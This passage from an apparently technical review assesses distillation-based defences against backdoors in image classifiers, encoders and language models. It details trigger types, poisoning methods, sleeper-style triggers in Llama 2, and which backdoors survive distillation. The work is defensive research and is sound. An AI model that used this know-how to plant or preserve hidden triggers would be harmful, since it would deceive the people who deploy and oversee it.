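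On CIFAR-10, the method works least well against WaNet. The student still had an ASR of 9.86%, ten times that of plain fine-tuning, and doubling the number of unlabelled images raised it to 16.67%. The teacher's probabilities on clean images may carry some information about the backdoor, in which case more images would transfer more of it. That would also explain why the WaNet ASR fell to 3.16% when Pang and colleagues gave the student only the teacher's chosen class for each image instead of its full probabilities. This change also lowered average clean accuracy over the six attacks by about one point.

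A heavily poisoned teacher can cause a similar problem. When the attacker poisoned 20% of the training images with the BadNets patch, the student's ASR was 19.3%, compared with 6.8% after fine-tuning. Pang and colleagues suggest that relabelling so many images as one class biases the teacher towards that class in general, and that the student inherits the bias.

### What the two methods require

| | Neural attention distillation | Backdoor Cleansing |
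|---|---|---|
| Labels | Correct labels for all images | None |
| Clean images in the main CIFAR-10 test | 2,500 | 2,500 |
| What the teacher must be like | Fine-tuning has removed most of its backdoor | It behaves normally on clean images |
| Suspect weights in the student at the start | All | About four-fifths |
| Training in the main CIFAR-10 test | 10 epochs for the teacher and 10 for the student | 100 epochs for the student |
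| Setting that is hard to choose | β | The share randomised in each layer |

Labels affect security as well as convenience, because a clean image can resemble a triggered one. Li and colleagues suspect that fine-tuning worked as well as it did partly because random cropping leaves black edges on some images, which look a little like the black-and-white BadNets trigger. Those images had correct labels, so they taught the model to ignore the pattern. In Backdoor Cleansing, the suspect teacher would supply the answers for those images instead. If it predicted the target class because of the black edges, the student would learn part of the backdoor.

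Neither method needs much computing. Backdoor Cleansing trains on 2,500 images for 100 epochs, while Pang and colleagues trained most of their backdoored CIFAR-10 models on 50,000 images for 200 epochs. The repair therefore processes about 2.5% as many images as the original training, counting repeats, but it also requires running the teacher. Neural attention distillation processes a fifth as many images as Backdoor Cleansing.

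### Results against newer attacks

The scores from 2021 and 2022 come from tests on small images and a few architectures, with settings the researchers chose themselves. Later tests of neural attention distillation have been less favourable. Dunnett and colleagues compared 16 defences in 122,236 experiments with eight attacks, three datasets and four architectures. Overall, neural attention distillation did about as well as plain fine-tuning, but its accuracy loss varied more and grew as clean data became scarcer.

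Differences in set-up may explain part of the gap between this result and the original one. The benchmark gave each defence at most 100 images per class (2% of CIFAR-10). It used attention weights of 500 and 1,000, whereas Li and colleagues used weights of 10,000 and 20,000 in a test with the trigger in the centre of the image. But a method that works only with well-chosen weights is less useful to a defender who can't measure the ASR.

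In 2025, Huo and Wolter tested the method against two attacks that appeared after it. BPP slightly reduces the number of colours in an image, which people hardly notice. Narcissus adds a faint pattern to training images without changing their labels. The table gives the ASR in per cent, with the label-consistent attack for comparison. The last column shows the results of Huo and Wolter's own method. CIFAR-100 is similar to CIFAR-10 but has 100 classes.

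| Dataset | Attack | Before | Fine-tuning | Neural attention distillation | NT-ML |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | BPP | 99.22 | 2.22 | 4.70 | 2.57 |
| CIFAR-10 | Narcissus | 86.48 | 14.11 | 13.34 | 8.96 |
| CIFAR-10 | Label-consistent | 99.97 | 54.37 | 44.86 | 1.92 |
| GTSRB | BPP | 92.86 | 67.06 | 63.85 | 1.15 |
| GTSRB | Narcissus | 61.70 | 18.80 | 16.01 | 8.81 |
| GTSRB | Label-consistent | 61.11 | 10.89 | 11.87 | 2.27 |
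| CIFAR-100 | BPP | 99.52 | 0.18 | 0.22 | 1.62 |
| CIFAR-100 | Narcissus | 55.81 | 5.43 | 5.38 | 7.64 |
| CIFAR-100 | Label-consistent | 84.43 | 21.24 | 10.22 | 9.70 |

Neural attention distillation gives results close to those of fine-tuning in most rows, as in the benchmark by Dunnett and colleagues. Whether an attack is new matters less than whether fine-tuning can remove it on the given dataset. BPP almost disappeared on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 but persisted on traffic signs. On CIFAR-100, the low ASRs came with a drop in average clean accuracy from 71.57% to 60.81%.

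A low ASR also doesn't mean that the model classifies triggered images correctly. Huo and Wolter found that after neural attention distillation on CIFAR-10, the model assigned only 4.70% of BPP images to the target class but classified just 65.54% of them correctly. The remaining errors can still be dangerous, for example if a car misreads a stop sign, even when the wrong class isn't the one the attacker chose.

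Backdoor Cleansing has no comparable test results, so its performance against BPP or Narcissus is unknown. Huo and Wolter mention it but don't test it. Dunnett and colleagues left it out because they believed it needed images from outside the classifier's domain, and testing several collections of such images would have taken too many resources. The method can use such images but doesn't require them, and its main results come from images within the classifier's domain.

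### NT-ML: distillation during training

Huo and Wolter designed NT-ML (non-target label training and mutual learning) for defenders who train their own classifier on a dataset that may be poisoned. It distills twice, first on the poisoned data and then on a small clean set.

The defender first trains a classifier in the usual way, which gives it the backdoor. The classifier ranks the attacker's class first for a poisoned image, but it often ranks the true class second. With BadNets, the true class was among the top two for more than 80% of triggered images. The defender then retrains the model on the same images to get a second network. The soft targets for this training are the first network's probabilities, leaving out the class named in each image's label.

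Suppose a poisoned photograph of a dog is labeled "truck", and the first network assigns probabilities of 0.90 to truck, 0.07 to dog, 0.02 to cat and 0.01 to deer. Removing truck and rescaling the rest gives 0.70 for dog, 0.20 for cat and 0.10 for deer. The true class now has the highest probability in the soft target, although nobody has identified the image as poisoned.

This step alone is not enough, since it only reduced the average ASR on CIFAR-10 from 94.43% to about 78%. The label-consistent attack had by far the largest drop, from 99.97% to 45.89%. After this step, the first network is more accurate, and the second is less affected by the trigger. In the mutual learning stage, the defender trains both networks on labelled clean images (5% of the training set in the main tests). The second network learns to match the first one's probabilities, while the first learns to match the second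 one's internal activations. The defender keeps the second network.

Mutual learning, which updates both networks, addresses the problem of the faulty teacher. When Huo and Wolter kept the first network fixed as the teacher, the student ended with high accuracy and a high attack success rate (ASR). When they reversed the roles, both were low. Mutual learning reduced the average ASR on CIFAR-10 to 3.30%, while clean accuracy fell from 91.12% to 88.02%. The average ASR was 3.79% on GTSRB and 3.88% on CIFAR-100.

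These results are better balanced than those of neural attention distillation, but Huo and Wolter chose their loss weights using a score that includes the ASR on CIFAR-10, though they then used the same weights for every attack and dataset. The extra retraining adds roughly 70% to the classifier's training time. Someone who has only downloaded a finished model can't use the method as designed, because its first stage needs the poisoned training data.

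## Does the student have to start from scratch?

Neural attention distillation and Backdoor Cleansing need little data because the student starts from weights that may contain the backdoor. Only experiments can show how much this reduces security.

*Can Distillation Mitigate Backdoor Attacks in Pre-trained Encoders?* (Han, Song and colleagues, 2024) compares students that differ only in their starting weights. An encoder is a network that turns an image into a feature vector, a list of numbers describing the image's content. Developers train encoders on unlabelled images and publish them. Other people then train small classifiers on the feature vectors for their own tasks, so a backdoor in the encoder can affect a classifier whose own training data are clean.

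### Three students for one backdoored encoder

The encoders were ResNet-18 networks trained on CIFAR-10 without its labels. The training method, SimCLR, trains a network to produce similar feature vectors for two altered versions of the same image and different vectors for different images. Han and colleagues then built classifiers for three other tasks: traffic signs (GTSRB), digits in photographs of house numbers (SVHN), and ordinary photographs in ten classes (STL10).

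The experiments used two attacks. In BadEncoder, the attacker modifies a trained encoder so that images with the trigger get feature vectors like those of the target class. In BASSL, the attacker adds triggers to some of the unlabelled training images. The defender has 5% of the training images, all clean.

The teacher was a copy of the suspect encoder, fine-tuned on the clean images. The student learned to match its attention maps at every layer, as in neural attention distillation. The researchers tried three students:

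- the backdoored encoder itself
- an untrained encoder with random weights
- a warmed-up encoder, which also began with random weights but first trained on the clean images with SimCLR

The table shows the results for BadEncoder. Each cell gives the ASR and the clean accuracy in per cent.

| Task | Undefended | Fine-tuned teacher | Backdoored student | Untrained student | Warmed-up student |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
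| GTSRB | 98.64 / 82.27 | 5.23 / 78.25 | 6.44 / 76.82 | 5.63 / 70.64 | 5.06 / 75.36 |
| SVHN | 99.14 / 69.32 | 37.06 / 56.99 | 51.71 / 59.98 | 34.95 / 70.93 | 28.53 / 63.92 |
| STL10 | 99.73 / 76.18 | 22.51 / 68.86 | 24.37 / 71.92 | 11.88 / 69.10 | 12.23 / 67.16 |
| Average | 99.17 / 75.92 | 21.60 / 68.03 | 27.50 / 69.54 | 17.48 / 70.22 | 15.27 / 68.81 |

The students without backdoored weights had lower ASRs than the backdoored student on all three tasks, and about the same average accuracy. The backdoored student's average ASR was 27.50%, compared with 21.60% for its own teacher. A defender who stopped after fine-tuning would therefore have had a more secure model, but with accuracy 1.5 points lower.

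Warming up the student did not raise average accuracy with this teacher. It raised accuracy on traffic signs but lowered it on house numbers. It was more useful with other teachers, which the researchers made by repairing the suspect encoder in different ways. With a fine-pruned teacher, the student that started from scratch classified 32.68% of traffic signs correctly, compared with 70.64% for the warmed-up student. With MOTH, a repair method that reconstructs a likely trigger and trains the model to ignore it, the figures were 19.46% and 55.62%.

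The next table averages the three BadEncoder tasks for each teacher, again with the ASR first.

| How the teacher was repaired | Backdoored student | Untrained student | Warmed-up student |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 27.50 / 69.54 | 17.48 / 70.22 | 15.27 / 68.81 |
| Fine-pruning | 19.67 / 68.19 | 17.97 / 57.02 | 15.01 / 70.82 |
| Adversarial neuron pruning | 32.48 / 69.92 | 17.37 / 64.13 | 25.23 / 69.17 |
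| MOTH | 17.51 / 63.56 | 18.52 / 52.99 | 19.28 / 66.24 |

The ranking of the students by ASR changes with the teacher, and with MOTH the backdoored student even has the lowest ASR. Against BASSL, the differences were smaller when the teacher was fine-tuned. The ASR fell from 62.01% to 9.32% for the backdoored student, 5.89% for the untrained one and 8.87% for the warmed-up one. Over both attacks and all four teachers, their ASRs averaged 19.5%, 12.8% and 13.2%, with clean accuracies of 68.1%, 63.3% and 68.6%. The warmed-up student was therefore almost as secure as the untrained one and avoided most of its loss of accuracy.

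Small differences in these tables deserve little weight, because some of the published figures look like copying errors. With the MOTH teacher on house numbers, the backdoored and untrained students have the same accuracy (71.01%) and the same ASR (27.17%). The study's text also gives the backdoored student's average ASR as 15.27%, which is the warmed-up student's figure.

### What a clean encoder would score

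An average ASR of 15% or 17% looks like a partial failure, but much of it may have nothing to do with the backdoor. Han and colleagues define the rate over all n test images:

ASR = (1/n) Σᵢ 1[f(xᵢ with trigger) = target class]

The term in brackets is 1 if the classifier f predicts the target class and 0 otherwise. As written, the sum includes images that already belong to the target class. If the target is "truck" and a clean classifier correctly recognises a truck with a white square in the corner, the formula counts that as a successful attack.

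Take a clean classifier with accuracy A on ten equally common classes, and suppose that it ignores the trigger and spreads its mistakes evenly. One-tenth of the images belong to the target class, and it labels a share A of them correctly. It also assigns one-ninth of its mistakes on the other images to the target class:

ASR = 0.1 × A + 0.9 × (1 − A)/9 = 0.1

The accuracy cancels out, so even a perfect classifier with no backdoor would have an ASR of 10%. Leaving out the images of the target class would reduce this to (1 − A)/9, or about 3% for a classifier that is 70% accurate.

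*BadEncoder* (Jia, Liu and Gong, 2021), which introduced the attack, measured this baseline by adding the trigger to test images and classifying them with clean encoders trained on CIFAR-10. The classifiers assigned 10.38% of the STL10 images to the target class, close to the calculated value, and 2.79% of the traffic signs, which have 43 classes. On SVHN the figure was 37.53%. The target there was the digit one, the most common class, and the clean classifier was only 58.50% accurate, so many of its mistakes may also have gone to that digit.

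The average of the three baselines is 16.9%, compared with 17.48% for the untrained student and 15.27% for the warmed-up one. Both students' ASRs are within two points of the baseline on STL10, below it on SVHN, and two to three points above it on traffic signs. The baseline could therefore account for nearly all of the remaining ASR in these two students. But the backdoored student's ASRs on SVHN and STL10 are each about 14 points higher than the clean encoder's, so some of the backdoor probably survived in that student.

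On SVHN, a clean encoder already sends more than a third of the triggered images to the target class, so the untrained student's ASR of 34.95% is not evidence of a backdoor. This also changes the interpretation of the high ASRs on SVHN, which Han and colleagues attribute to distracting digits at the edges of the images. They think these digits make the model more susceptible to the backdoor.

The comparison is only approximate. Jia, Liu and Gong trained their clean encoders for 1,000 epochs, whereas the later study used 300. But the undefended accuracies and ASRs in the two papers match to two decimal places, so both may have used the same backdoored encoders. The baseline also does not apply to BASSL, for which the untrained student had an ASR of only 3.31% on SVHN. A proper control would put a clean encoder through the same distillation and test it with the same trigger.

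Some results are harder to attribute to the baseline. With a trigger of 15 by 15 pixels, distillation left an ASR of 36.27% on STL10, although a square that covers more than a fifth of the image could confuse a clean classifier too. Against BLTO, an attack that optimises the trigger together with the encoder's features, distillation reduced the ASR only from 52.45% to 40.95%. Han and colleagues suggest that BLTO mixes the trigger's features with those that represent ordinary content. Distillation reduced the ASR of two other recent attacks, CTRL and DRUPE, to 9.68% and 11.37%.

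### When a fresh student still learns the backdoor

In these experiments, fine-tuning had already removed much of the teacher's backdoor. Han, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Mutual Information Guided Backdoor Mitigation for Pre-trained Encoders*, instead used the unrepaired suspect encoder as the teacher for a student with random weights. They had 2,000 clean images, 4% of the CIFAR-10 training set.

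Their method, MIMIC, compares the feature vectors of teacher and student, and also trains the student with a contrastive loss like SimCLR's. Another term compares the two models' attention maps, giving more weight to layers whose outputs carry more information about the teacher's final feature vector, because the researchers expect those layers to hold most of the useful knowledge. Across two pre-training datasets and three tasks for each, MIMIC reduced BadEncoder's average ASR from 97.67% to 8.14%. Average accuracy was 76.77%, slightly higher than the undefended encoder's 76.30%.

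However, when Han, Sun and colleagues removed the attention term and its layer weights, the student's attack success rate was 69.04%. This test used traffic signs, where a clean encoder's rate would be around 3%. The student started with random weights and trained on clean images, so neither inherited weights nor training images containing the trigger can explain the result.

The study's explanation is that copying complete feature vectors also copies the backdoor, but this doesn't explain how clean images reveal the teacher's response to the trigger. The trigger was a white square covering about a tenth of the image, and ordinary photographs can have bright corners that resemble it, so the teacher may respond to them a little. A long feature vector would also expose more of this response than a few class probabilities. The study doesn't test this idea, which alone would not explain why adding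 attention maps for the same images reduced the ASR to 1.36%. The 69.04% comes from only one encoder and one task, but it shows that random starting weights do not guarantee a clean student.

Other evidence comes from students that could not have inherited the teacher's weights because they had a different shape. *Robust Knowledge Distillation Based on Feature Variance Against Backdoored Teacher Model* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) distilled large image classifiers into smaller ones by matching their internal features. It used two attacks chosen because they survive such distillation, CKD and the latent backdoor attack (LBA). CKD makes the trigger drive selected neurons towards a fixed value, and LBA ties the trigger to features in the middle of the network.

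RobustKD is a defence based on the observation that internal features vary more in backdoored models than in clean ones. Before distillation, it learns a correction that reduces this variance in the teacher's features while preserving correct classification. The student then learns from the corrected features.

Chen and colleagues report that students with architectures similar to the teacher's kept more of the backdoor. The table lists their CIFAR-100 results in order of student size, with ASR in per cent. WRN stands for wide residual network, and the two numbers after it are the number of layers and the width factor. The researchers class two students, WRN 28-2 and WRN 16-4, as similar to their teacher.

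| Teacher | Student | Student weights (millions) | CKD, plain distillation | CKD, RobustKD | LBA, plain distillation | LBA, RobustKD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WRN 28-4 | WRN 16-2 | 0.70 | 90.17 | 4.32 | 80.46 | 2.67 |
| WRN 28-4 | ResNet 56 | 0.86 | 93.58 | 3.31 | 72.84 | 0.72 |
| WRN 28-4 | WRN 28-2 | 1.47 | 94.05 | 10.94 | 80.13 | 3.56 |
| WRN 28-4 | WRN 16-4 | 2.77 | 96.13 | 13.32 | 74.58 | 1.61 |
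| Pyramid-200 | Pyramid-110 | 3.91 | 92.38 | 8.46 | 77.83 | 7.15 |
| Pyramid-200 | WRN 28-4 | 5.87 | 95.68 | 10.54 | 76.42 | 5.69 |

Similarity makes a clear difference only for CKD under RobustKD, where the two similar students kept 10.94% and 13.32%, while the same teacher's other students kept 3% to 4%. With plain distillation, the differences are within the noise. Another test of WRN 16-2 in the same paper gave 96.14% for CKD instead of 90.17%.

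Size could explain the pattern just as well, because both similar students have more weights than the two they are compared with. The largest student, WRN 28-4, kept 10.54% although its teacher came from a different family of networks, while Pyramid-110 kept less with a teacher from its own family. The difference was smaller but in the same direction when Chen and colleagues tested a version of CKD that hides the rise in variance. The similar students kept 16.14% and 19.43%, and the other two kept 14.42% and 12.86%.

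The coverage argument implies that clean images will teach no student the trigger, whatever its architecture, so it can't explain a difference between architectures. It also fails for CKD and LBA, which have ASRs above 70% after plain distillation. These attacks tie the trigger to internal features that the student is trained to copy. A student with more capacity, or with layers that correspond more closely to the teacher's, might copy those features more exactly and so reproduce more of the backdoor. This could plausibly explain the RobustKD results, but testing it would require students of the same size with different architectures.

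### Adding noise instead of starting again

Training a large language model from random weights can mean repeating much of the original training. Damaging the existing weights and then repairing them by distillation takes less compute. Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) developed this method in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* for a different problem, removing capabilities that a developer knows about and does not want, such as knowledge useful for making weapons. Ordinary unlearning methods train a model to stop showing such a capability, but a few steps of fine-tuning can bring it back.

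One of their experiments isolates the effect of the starting weights. They trained a small language model on English and Korean text, and another, the oracle, on English alone. They then distilled the oracle into two students, one that started with the bilingual model's weights and one that started with random weights. Both students learned to match the oracle's outputs almost perfectly. But when they were fine-tuned on Korean, the student that started with the bilingual model's weights learned it much faster, while the one that started with random weights learned about as slowly as the oracle. The same difference appeared with arithmetic, where the unwanted skills were multiplication and division. Two models can therefore behave alike on the distillation data while one still has knowledge that doesn't show in its outputs.

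In practice there is no oracle, so Lee, Foote and colleagues used a conventionally unlearned model as the teacher. Distilling it into a randomly initialized student made relearning much slower in both settings, but the result depended on the quality of the teacher. In arithmetic, one unlearning method produced a teacher with 80% accuracy on the wanted skills and 1.3% on the unwanted ones, while another method's teacher had 62% and 6.8%. The first teacher's student resisted relearning better.

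Their cheaper method, UNDO, has three steps. The developer suppresses the unwanted capability with an unlearning method, makes a damaged copy of the resulting model, and trains that copy to match the undamaged one. The student's starting weights are

θ(student) = (1 − α) · θ(suppressed) + α · β · N

where N is random noise of the kind used to initialise a new network. The mixing coefficient α sets how much of the old weights to remove, and β scales the noise. With α = 0 the student is an exact copy, and with both at 1 it is a new random network. For α = 0.6 and β = 0.1, a weight of 0.50 shrinks to 0.20. If the random draw for that weight is −0.30, the noise term is −0.018 and the student starts with 0.182.

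Lee, Foote and colleagues then distilled each student until it reached 95% of the teacher's performance on the wanted skills or had gone through the pre-training data once. Higher values of α made relearning slower but required more distillation. In the language experiment, robustness rose roughly in proportion to compute. An α of 0.2 had a noticeable effect there, while the arithmetic experiment required at least 0.55. The scale of the noise mattered much less than α, and shrinking the weights without adding noise could also work. At its strongest setting, UNDO resisted relearning as well as a model trained from scratch without the unwanted data, using 60% to 80% of the compute needed to train that model.

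The advantage was smaller on a real model. The researchers applied UNDO to Gemma-2-2B, an open language model with about two billion weights, and tested it on questions related to biological and cyber weapons. The model relearned the material more slowly, but its score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell by 4.88% on average. Some other methods reached a similar balance between resisting relearning and keeping general knowledge. The researchers suspect they trained the student too little, since their distillation data amounted to only 0.015% of the model's original training corpus.

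UNDO removes capabilities, and Lee, Foote and colleagues did not test it on triggered backdoors. Their teacher no longer showed the unwanted capability, and the distillation data included Korean text or multiplication problems, so the student could learn the teacher's suppressed responses to these inputs directly. A backdoored teacher still shows the target behaviour when the input contains the trigger, and the clean data contain no examples that would teach the student to respond to the trigger differently.

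The finding that carries over is that matching a harmless teacher's outputs does not erase what the student's old weights contain. Damage spread over the whole network can weaken what remains, but the downside grows with the damage. By the measure used in the UNDO experiments, Pang and colleagues' partly randomised student starts much closer to a copy than to a fresh student.

The overall amount of change can also be misleading, because a model can move far from its original weights and still easily relearn an unwanted capability if the changes are in the wrong place. *Distance Is Not Enough* (2026) argues that an unlearned model resists relearning when the changes fall on the weights that the capability depends on and spare those needed for other skills. Finding the weights to change requires examples of what the model should forget, which for a backdoor would be triggered inputs. Without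 them, the defender can only add noise broadly, so it makes sense to add as much as the student can recover from with the available data and computing.

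## Does it work on fine-tuned language models?

Someone who wants to replace a suspect language model can usually download another pretrained model to use as the student. This avoids the two difficult options for image classifiers, training from random weights and damaging the suspect model's own weights. The student can already write fluently and often refuses harmful requests, so distillation only has to teach it what the suspect model does better.

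### What changes when the output is text

A language model produces a set of probabilities for every token of its answer, and each set depends on the prompt and on the tokens before it. Logit distillation adds up the differences over the whole answer:

L = Σₜ KL(p(· | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁) ‖ q(· | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁))

Here x is the prompt, y₁ to yₜ₋₁ are the tokens so far, and p and q are the teacher's and student's probabilities for the next token. The prompts usually come from a public collection and the teacher generates the answers, although in on-policy distillation the student generates them and the teacher scores each token.

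An answer of 200 tokens gives 200 comparisons between the student's predictions and the teacher's, each over a vocabulary of tens of thousands of tokens. The student learns much more about the teacher from one prompt than it would from one image. If the backdoor slightly changes the teacher's answers to clean prompts, the student learns those changes too. A defender who searches only the prompts for suspicious words also misses part of the input, because the model predicts each token of an answer from the tokens before it.

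Fine-tuning the student on the teacher's written answers, rather than its logits, works even if the two models have different vocabularies. Small changes in the teacher's probabilities also rarely show up in these answers. Suppose a clean prompt contains a word that the teacher weakly associates with its trigger, and this raises the probability of starting with a refusal to 2%, while one ordinary first token has the other 98%. At a sampling temperature of 0.7, the refusal appears in only about one answer in 260. Logit distillation trains the student on that 2% probability every time the prompt comes up.

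*Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation* measured this difference with a backdoor that makes a model refuse when the prompt contains certain common words. Four students refused an average of 0.75% of triggered prompts before distillation. They refused 1.12% after training on the teacher's answers to ordinary instructions, and 57.50% after matching the teacher's token probabilities on the same kind of prompt.

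Copying text transferred at least as much knowledge as copying probabilities. In a separate test, the teachers had learned to answer school science questions from ARC-Challenge, a multiple-choice benchmark. The students' average accuracy rose from 72.74% to 75.90% when they copied text and to 75.24% when they copied probabilities. Text therefore looks like the safer choice for a defender. However, the backdoor and the science knowledge were in different teachers, so no student had to learn the knowledge without also learning the backdoor.

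### Six backdoored Llama 2 models

De Muri and colleagues tested logit distillation, the riskier method, on six existing backdoored models. Each is a Llama 2 model that answers harmful requests when its trigger is present. Five came from BackdoorLLM, a public collection for testing attacks and defences. The sixth, RLHF-p, came from researchers who planted its backdoor through reinforcement learning from human feedback, the training stage in which a model learns from people's preferences between answers.

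The prompts came from Alpaca, a set of 52,000 general instructions. Each teacher generated the answers, and the student, a clean Llama 2 Chat model with 7 billion parameters, learned to match the teacher's token probabilities. By default, training updated all of the student's weights and made two passes over the data in batches of eight.

They then gave the teachers and students 300 harmful requests, 30 from each of ten categories, with and without the trigger. Another language model graded each answer from 1 to 5, and only answers scoring above 4 counted as harmful. The results are percentages.

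| Backdoor | Trigger | Teacher ASR | Teacher FTR | Student ASR | Student FTR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | One rare word | 23.3 | 2.7 | 0.7 | 3.0 |
| MTBA | Any one of three words | 10.3 | 5.0 | 4.3 | 4.3 |
| CTBA | Three words together | 36.7 | 5.3 | 3.7 | 4.3 |
| Sleeper | A phrase giving the year as 2024 | 21.0 | 4.7 | 5.7 | 3.7 |
| VPI | A phrase about discussing OpenAI | 19.3 | 3.3 | 5.0 | 2.0 |
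| RLHF-p | One word at the end of the prompt | 93.3 | 12.7 | 2.0 | 1.3 |

No student had an ASR above 5.7%. For BadNets, MTBA and CTBA, the student complied no more often with the trigger than without it. The trigger increased compliance most for VPI, from 2.0% to 5.0%, which is nine more requests out of 300 on average over three runs.

The students' low attack success rates (ASR) are weaker evidence than they seem, because five of the teachers had an ASR of only 10% to 37%. The MTBA trigger raised its teacher's ASR by 5.3 percentage points, so the student had little backdoor behavior to learn. The best evidence comes from RLHF-p, where the ASR fell from 93.3% in the teacher to 2.0% in the student. But a careful user might have rejected this teacher anyway, since it answered 12.7% of harmful requests without the trigger.

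A low ASR would also mean little if the student had hardly changed during training. MMLU scores suggest that the RLHF-p student did change. The unmodified Llama 2 model scored 46% on this knowledge test, while the RLHF-p teacher and its student both scored 38%. The student copied the teacher closely enough to lose knowledge but didn't learn the backdoor. The other five teachers and their students scored about the same as the unmodified model, so their scores don't show how much the students learned.

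De Muri and colleagues attribute the low rates to the rarity of the triggers, whose words appear in at most about 1% of Alpaca's instructions. But 1% would be roughly 520 instructions, so the data may not have been entirely clean. Most instructions in Alpaca are harmless, and a chat model would answer them with or without the backdoor. The student could therefore be trained on prompts containing the trigger without being trained on the teacher's answers to harmful requests. They also built a backdoor from common words, which survived distillation.

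Whether the attacker changes the labels of the poisoned examples may also matter. In *Why Are LLM Backdoor Defenses Fragmented?*, Zeng, Niu and colleagues (2026) split a model's internal activity into separate features and examined the 60 that contributed most to a backdoor. Of these, 9 to 13 were also active on clean inputs and became stronger with the trigger when the attacker had changed the labels, compared with 23 to 26 when the labels were left correct. The coverage argument works best when the trigger's features are inactive on clean inputs, so backdoors made with correctly labeled examples may pass to students more easily. De Muri and colleagues did not compare the two kinds.

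### Where does a clean student come from?

The answer depends on when the attacker added the backdoor. If they added it during fine-tuning, the model from before fine-tuning doesn't have it, and the defender can use that model as the student. It is safer to get that model from its original developer than from the person who uploaded the suspect model, who could supply an altered copy. If the suspect model consists of a base model and a separate LoRA file (a small addition to the weights that leaves the originals unchanged), the defender can leave out the LoRA file, provided the base model is clean.

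There is some evidence that a pretrained model is a good reference for repairing its fine-tuned version. Zeng and colleagues repaired backdoored versions of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct by resetting suspicious features to their values in the public pretrained model. The average ASR fell to at most 8.1% for backdoors with changed labels and 9.6% for those with correct labels. With a clean fine-tuned model as the reference, the figures were 6.1% and 6.2%. But the researchers had planted the backdoors themselves during fine-tuning, so they knew the pretrained model didn't contain them.

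If the base model already has the backdoor, a student made from it has the backdoor too, and distillation on clean data does little to remove it. *BeDKD* (Wu, Wen and colleagues, 2025) tested an extreme version of this with BERT, a small language model often used to classify text. Each student started as an exact copy of its backdoored teacher and was distilled on clean data. Across six attacks on a film-review task, the ASR still averaged 92.9%, and for two of them it stayed at 100%.

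A base model from another developer would reduce this risk but not eliminate it, since both developers may have trained on the same poisoned web pages. The defender would also have to check that the two models' vocabularies match before using logit distillation, or else train the student on text the teacher generates.

### Why use the suspect model at all?

A defender with a clean base model could fine-tune it on their own task without using the suspect model's outputs, but this requires correct labels. Suppose a company has downloaded a model that sorts customer complaints by cause, and the company has 50,000 old complaints whose causes nobody recorded. The suspect model can label these complaints, and a clean student can learn the task from those labels. If the company already had enough correct labels, it would have little reason to risk training on the suspect model's outputs.

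The Llama 2 experiment doesn't show how well this works, because the clean student was already about as capable as its teachers. *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation* has a better test. A teacher fine-tuned on the training questions from ARC-Challenge, a science benchmark, scored 80.63% on the test questions, while a smaller clean student scored 50.00%. After training on the teacher's answers to general instructions, the student scored 57.25%. With a teacher that hadn't trained on the science questions, the student scored 49.23%, so the gain came from the teacher's training on those questions.

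The student gained about a quarter of the difference between its score and the teacher's, even though the prompts weren't designed to teach science. Prompts from the actual task, which the defender already has in the complaints example, should transfer more.

### A small clean teacher for a large suspect model

Sometimes the defender has labels but no clean model as large as the suspect one. For this situation, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2024) propose W2SDefense in *Unlearning Backdoor Attacks for LLMs with Weak-to-Strong Knowledge Distillation*. It reverses the usual roles by using a small clean model to teach a large backdoored one.

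The defender first fine-tunes all the weights of a trusted BERT model, which has 110 million parameters, on clean labelled examples of the task. This BERT model then becomes the teacher. The student is the suspect model, and training changes it only through a LoRA addition. The student's loss has three parts:

L = α · (−ln q*) + β · T² · KL(p ‖ q) + γ · mean((hₛ − hₜ)²)

The first two terms are the usual label and distillation losses. The third compares the student's and teacher's final hidden states, hₛ and hₜ, which are the lists of numbers from which each model computes its answer. The two lists differ in length, so an extra layer on the teacher converts hₜ to the length of hₛ. The temperature T is 2, and α, β and γ weight the three terms.

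Zhao and colleagues tested LLaMA3-8B, Vicuna-7B and Qwen2.5-7B on SST-2 (film reviews), CR (product reviews) and AG's News (news articles, which the model sorts by topic). The triggers were a rare string of letters (BadNets), a complete sentence (InSent) and a particular sentence structure (SynAttack). For comparison, they trained each backdoored model with LoRA on the clean labels alone. The next table shows averages over the three models. Each cell gives the ASR and then the clean accuracy, both in per cent.

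| Task | Attack | LoRA on clean labels | W2SDefense |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | BadNets | 97.5 / 96.0 | 5.2 / 96.2 |
| SST-2 | InSent | 91.1 / 96.1 | 10.2 / 95.6 |
| SST-2 | SynAttack | 19.8 / 96.1 | 15.7 / 95.8 |
| CR | BadNets | 95.4 / 93.8 | 5.8 / 93.2 |
| CR | InSent | 94.0 / 93.1 | 11.2 / 91.6 |
| CR | SynAttack | 20.3 / 90.4 | 13.5 / 91.0 |
| AG's News | BadNets | 93.4 / 92.8 | 7.7 / 91.9 |
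| AG's News | InSent | 93.9 / 93.2 | 16.6 / 91.3 |
| AG's News | SynAttack | 89.2 / 92.4 | 33.6 / 92.2 |

W2SDefense removes most of the effect of the first two triggers and lowers accuracy by at most two points. It works less well against SynAttack on news articles, where Vicuna's ASR was still 46.8% after the defence. On reviews, SynAttack had a low ASR even before the defence, so the small reductions there are little evidence of how well the defence works.

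Copying the teacher's probabilities contributes surprisingly little. In a test against InSent on SST-2, Zhao and colleagues trained the models with different parts of the loss. The ASR is in per cent.

| Parts of the loss | LLaMA3 | Vicuna | Qwen2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels | 99.89 | 90.21 | 83.06 |
| Labels and probabilities | 84.27 | 91.20 | 68.54 |
| Labels and hidden states | 5.39 | 5.83 | 32.56 |
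| All three | 9.13 | 10.89 | 10.89 |

The weak result for matching probabilities fits the coverage argument. Matching hidden states may work better because it forces a much larger change inside the suspect model, which has to organise clean inputs the way BERT does. This may disrupt the connection between the trigger and the target label. Zhao and colleagues don't test this explanation directly.

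Changing more weights can also weaken a backdoor without a teacher. When the researchers fine-tuned every weight of the suspect models on SST-2, the BadNets ASR fell to 7.37% for LLaMA3 and 17.38% for Vicuna, but stayed at 80.74% for Qwen2.5. W2SDefense reduced it to 7.04% for Qwen2.5, so its advantage is greatest where ordinary fine-tuning fails. However, W2SDefense leaves the poisoned weights in the deployed model. The LoRA addition has to cancel their response to the trigger, and removing the addition would restore the backdoor.

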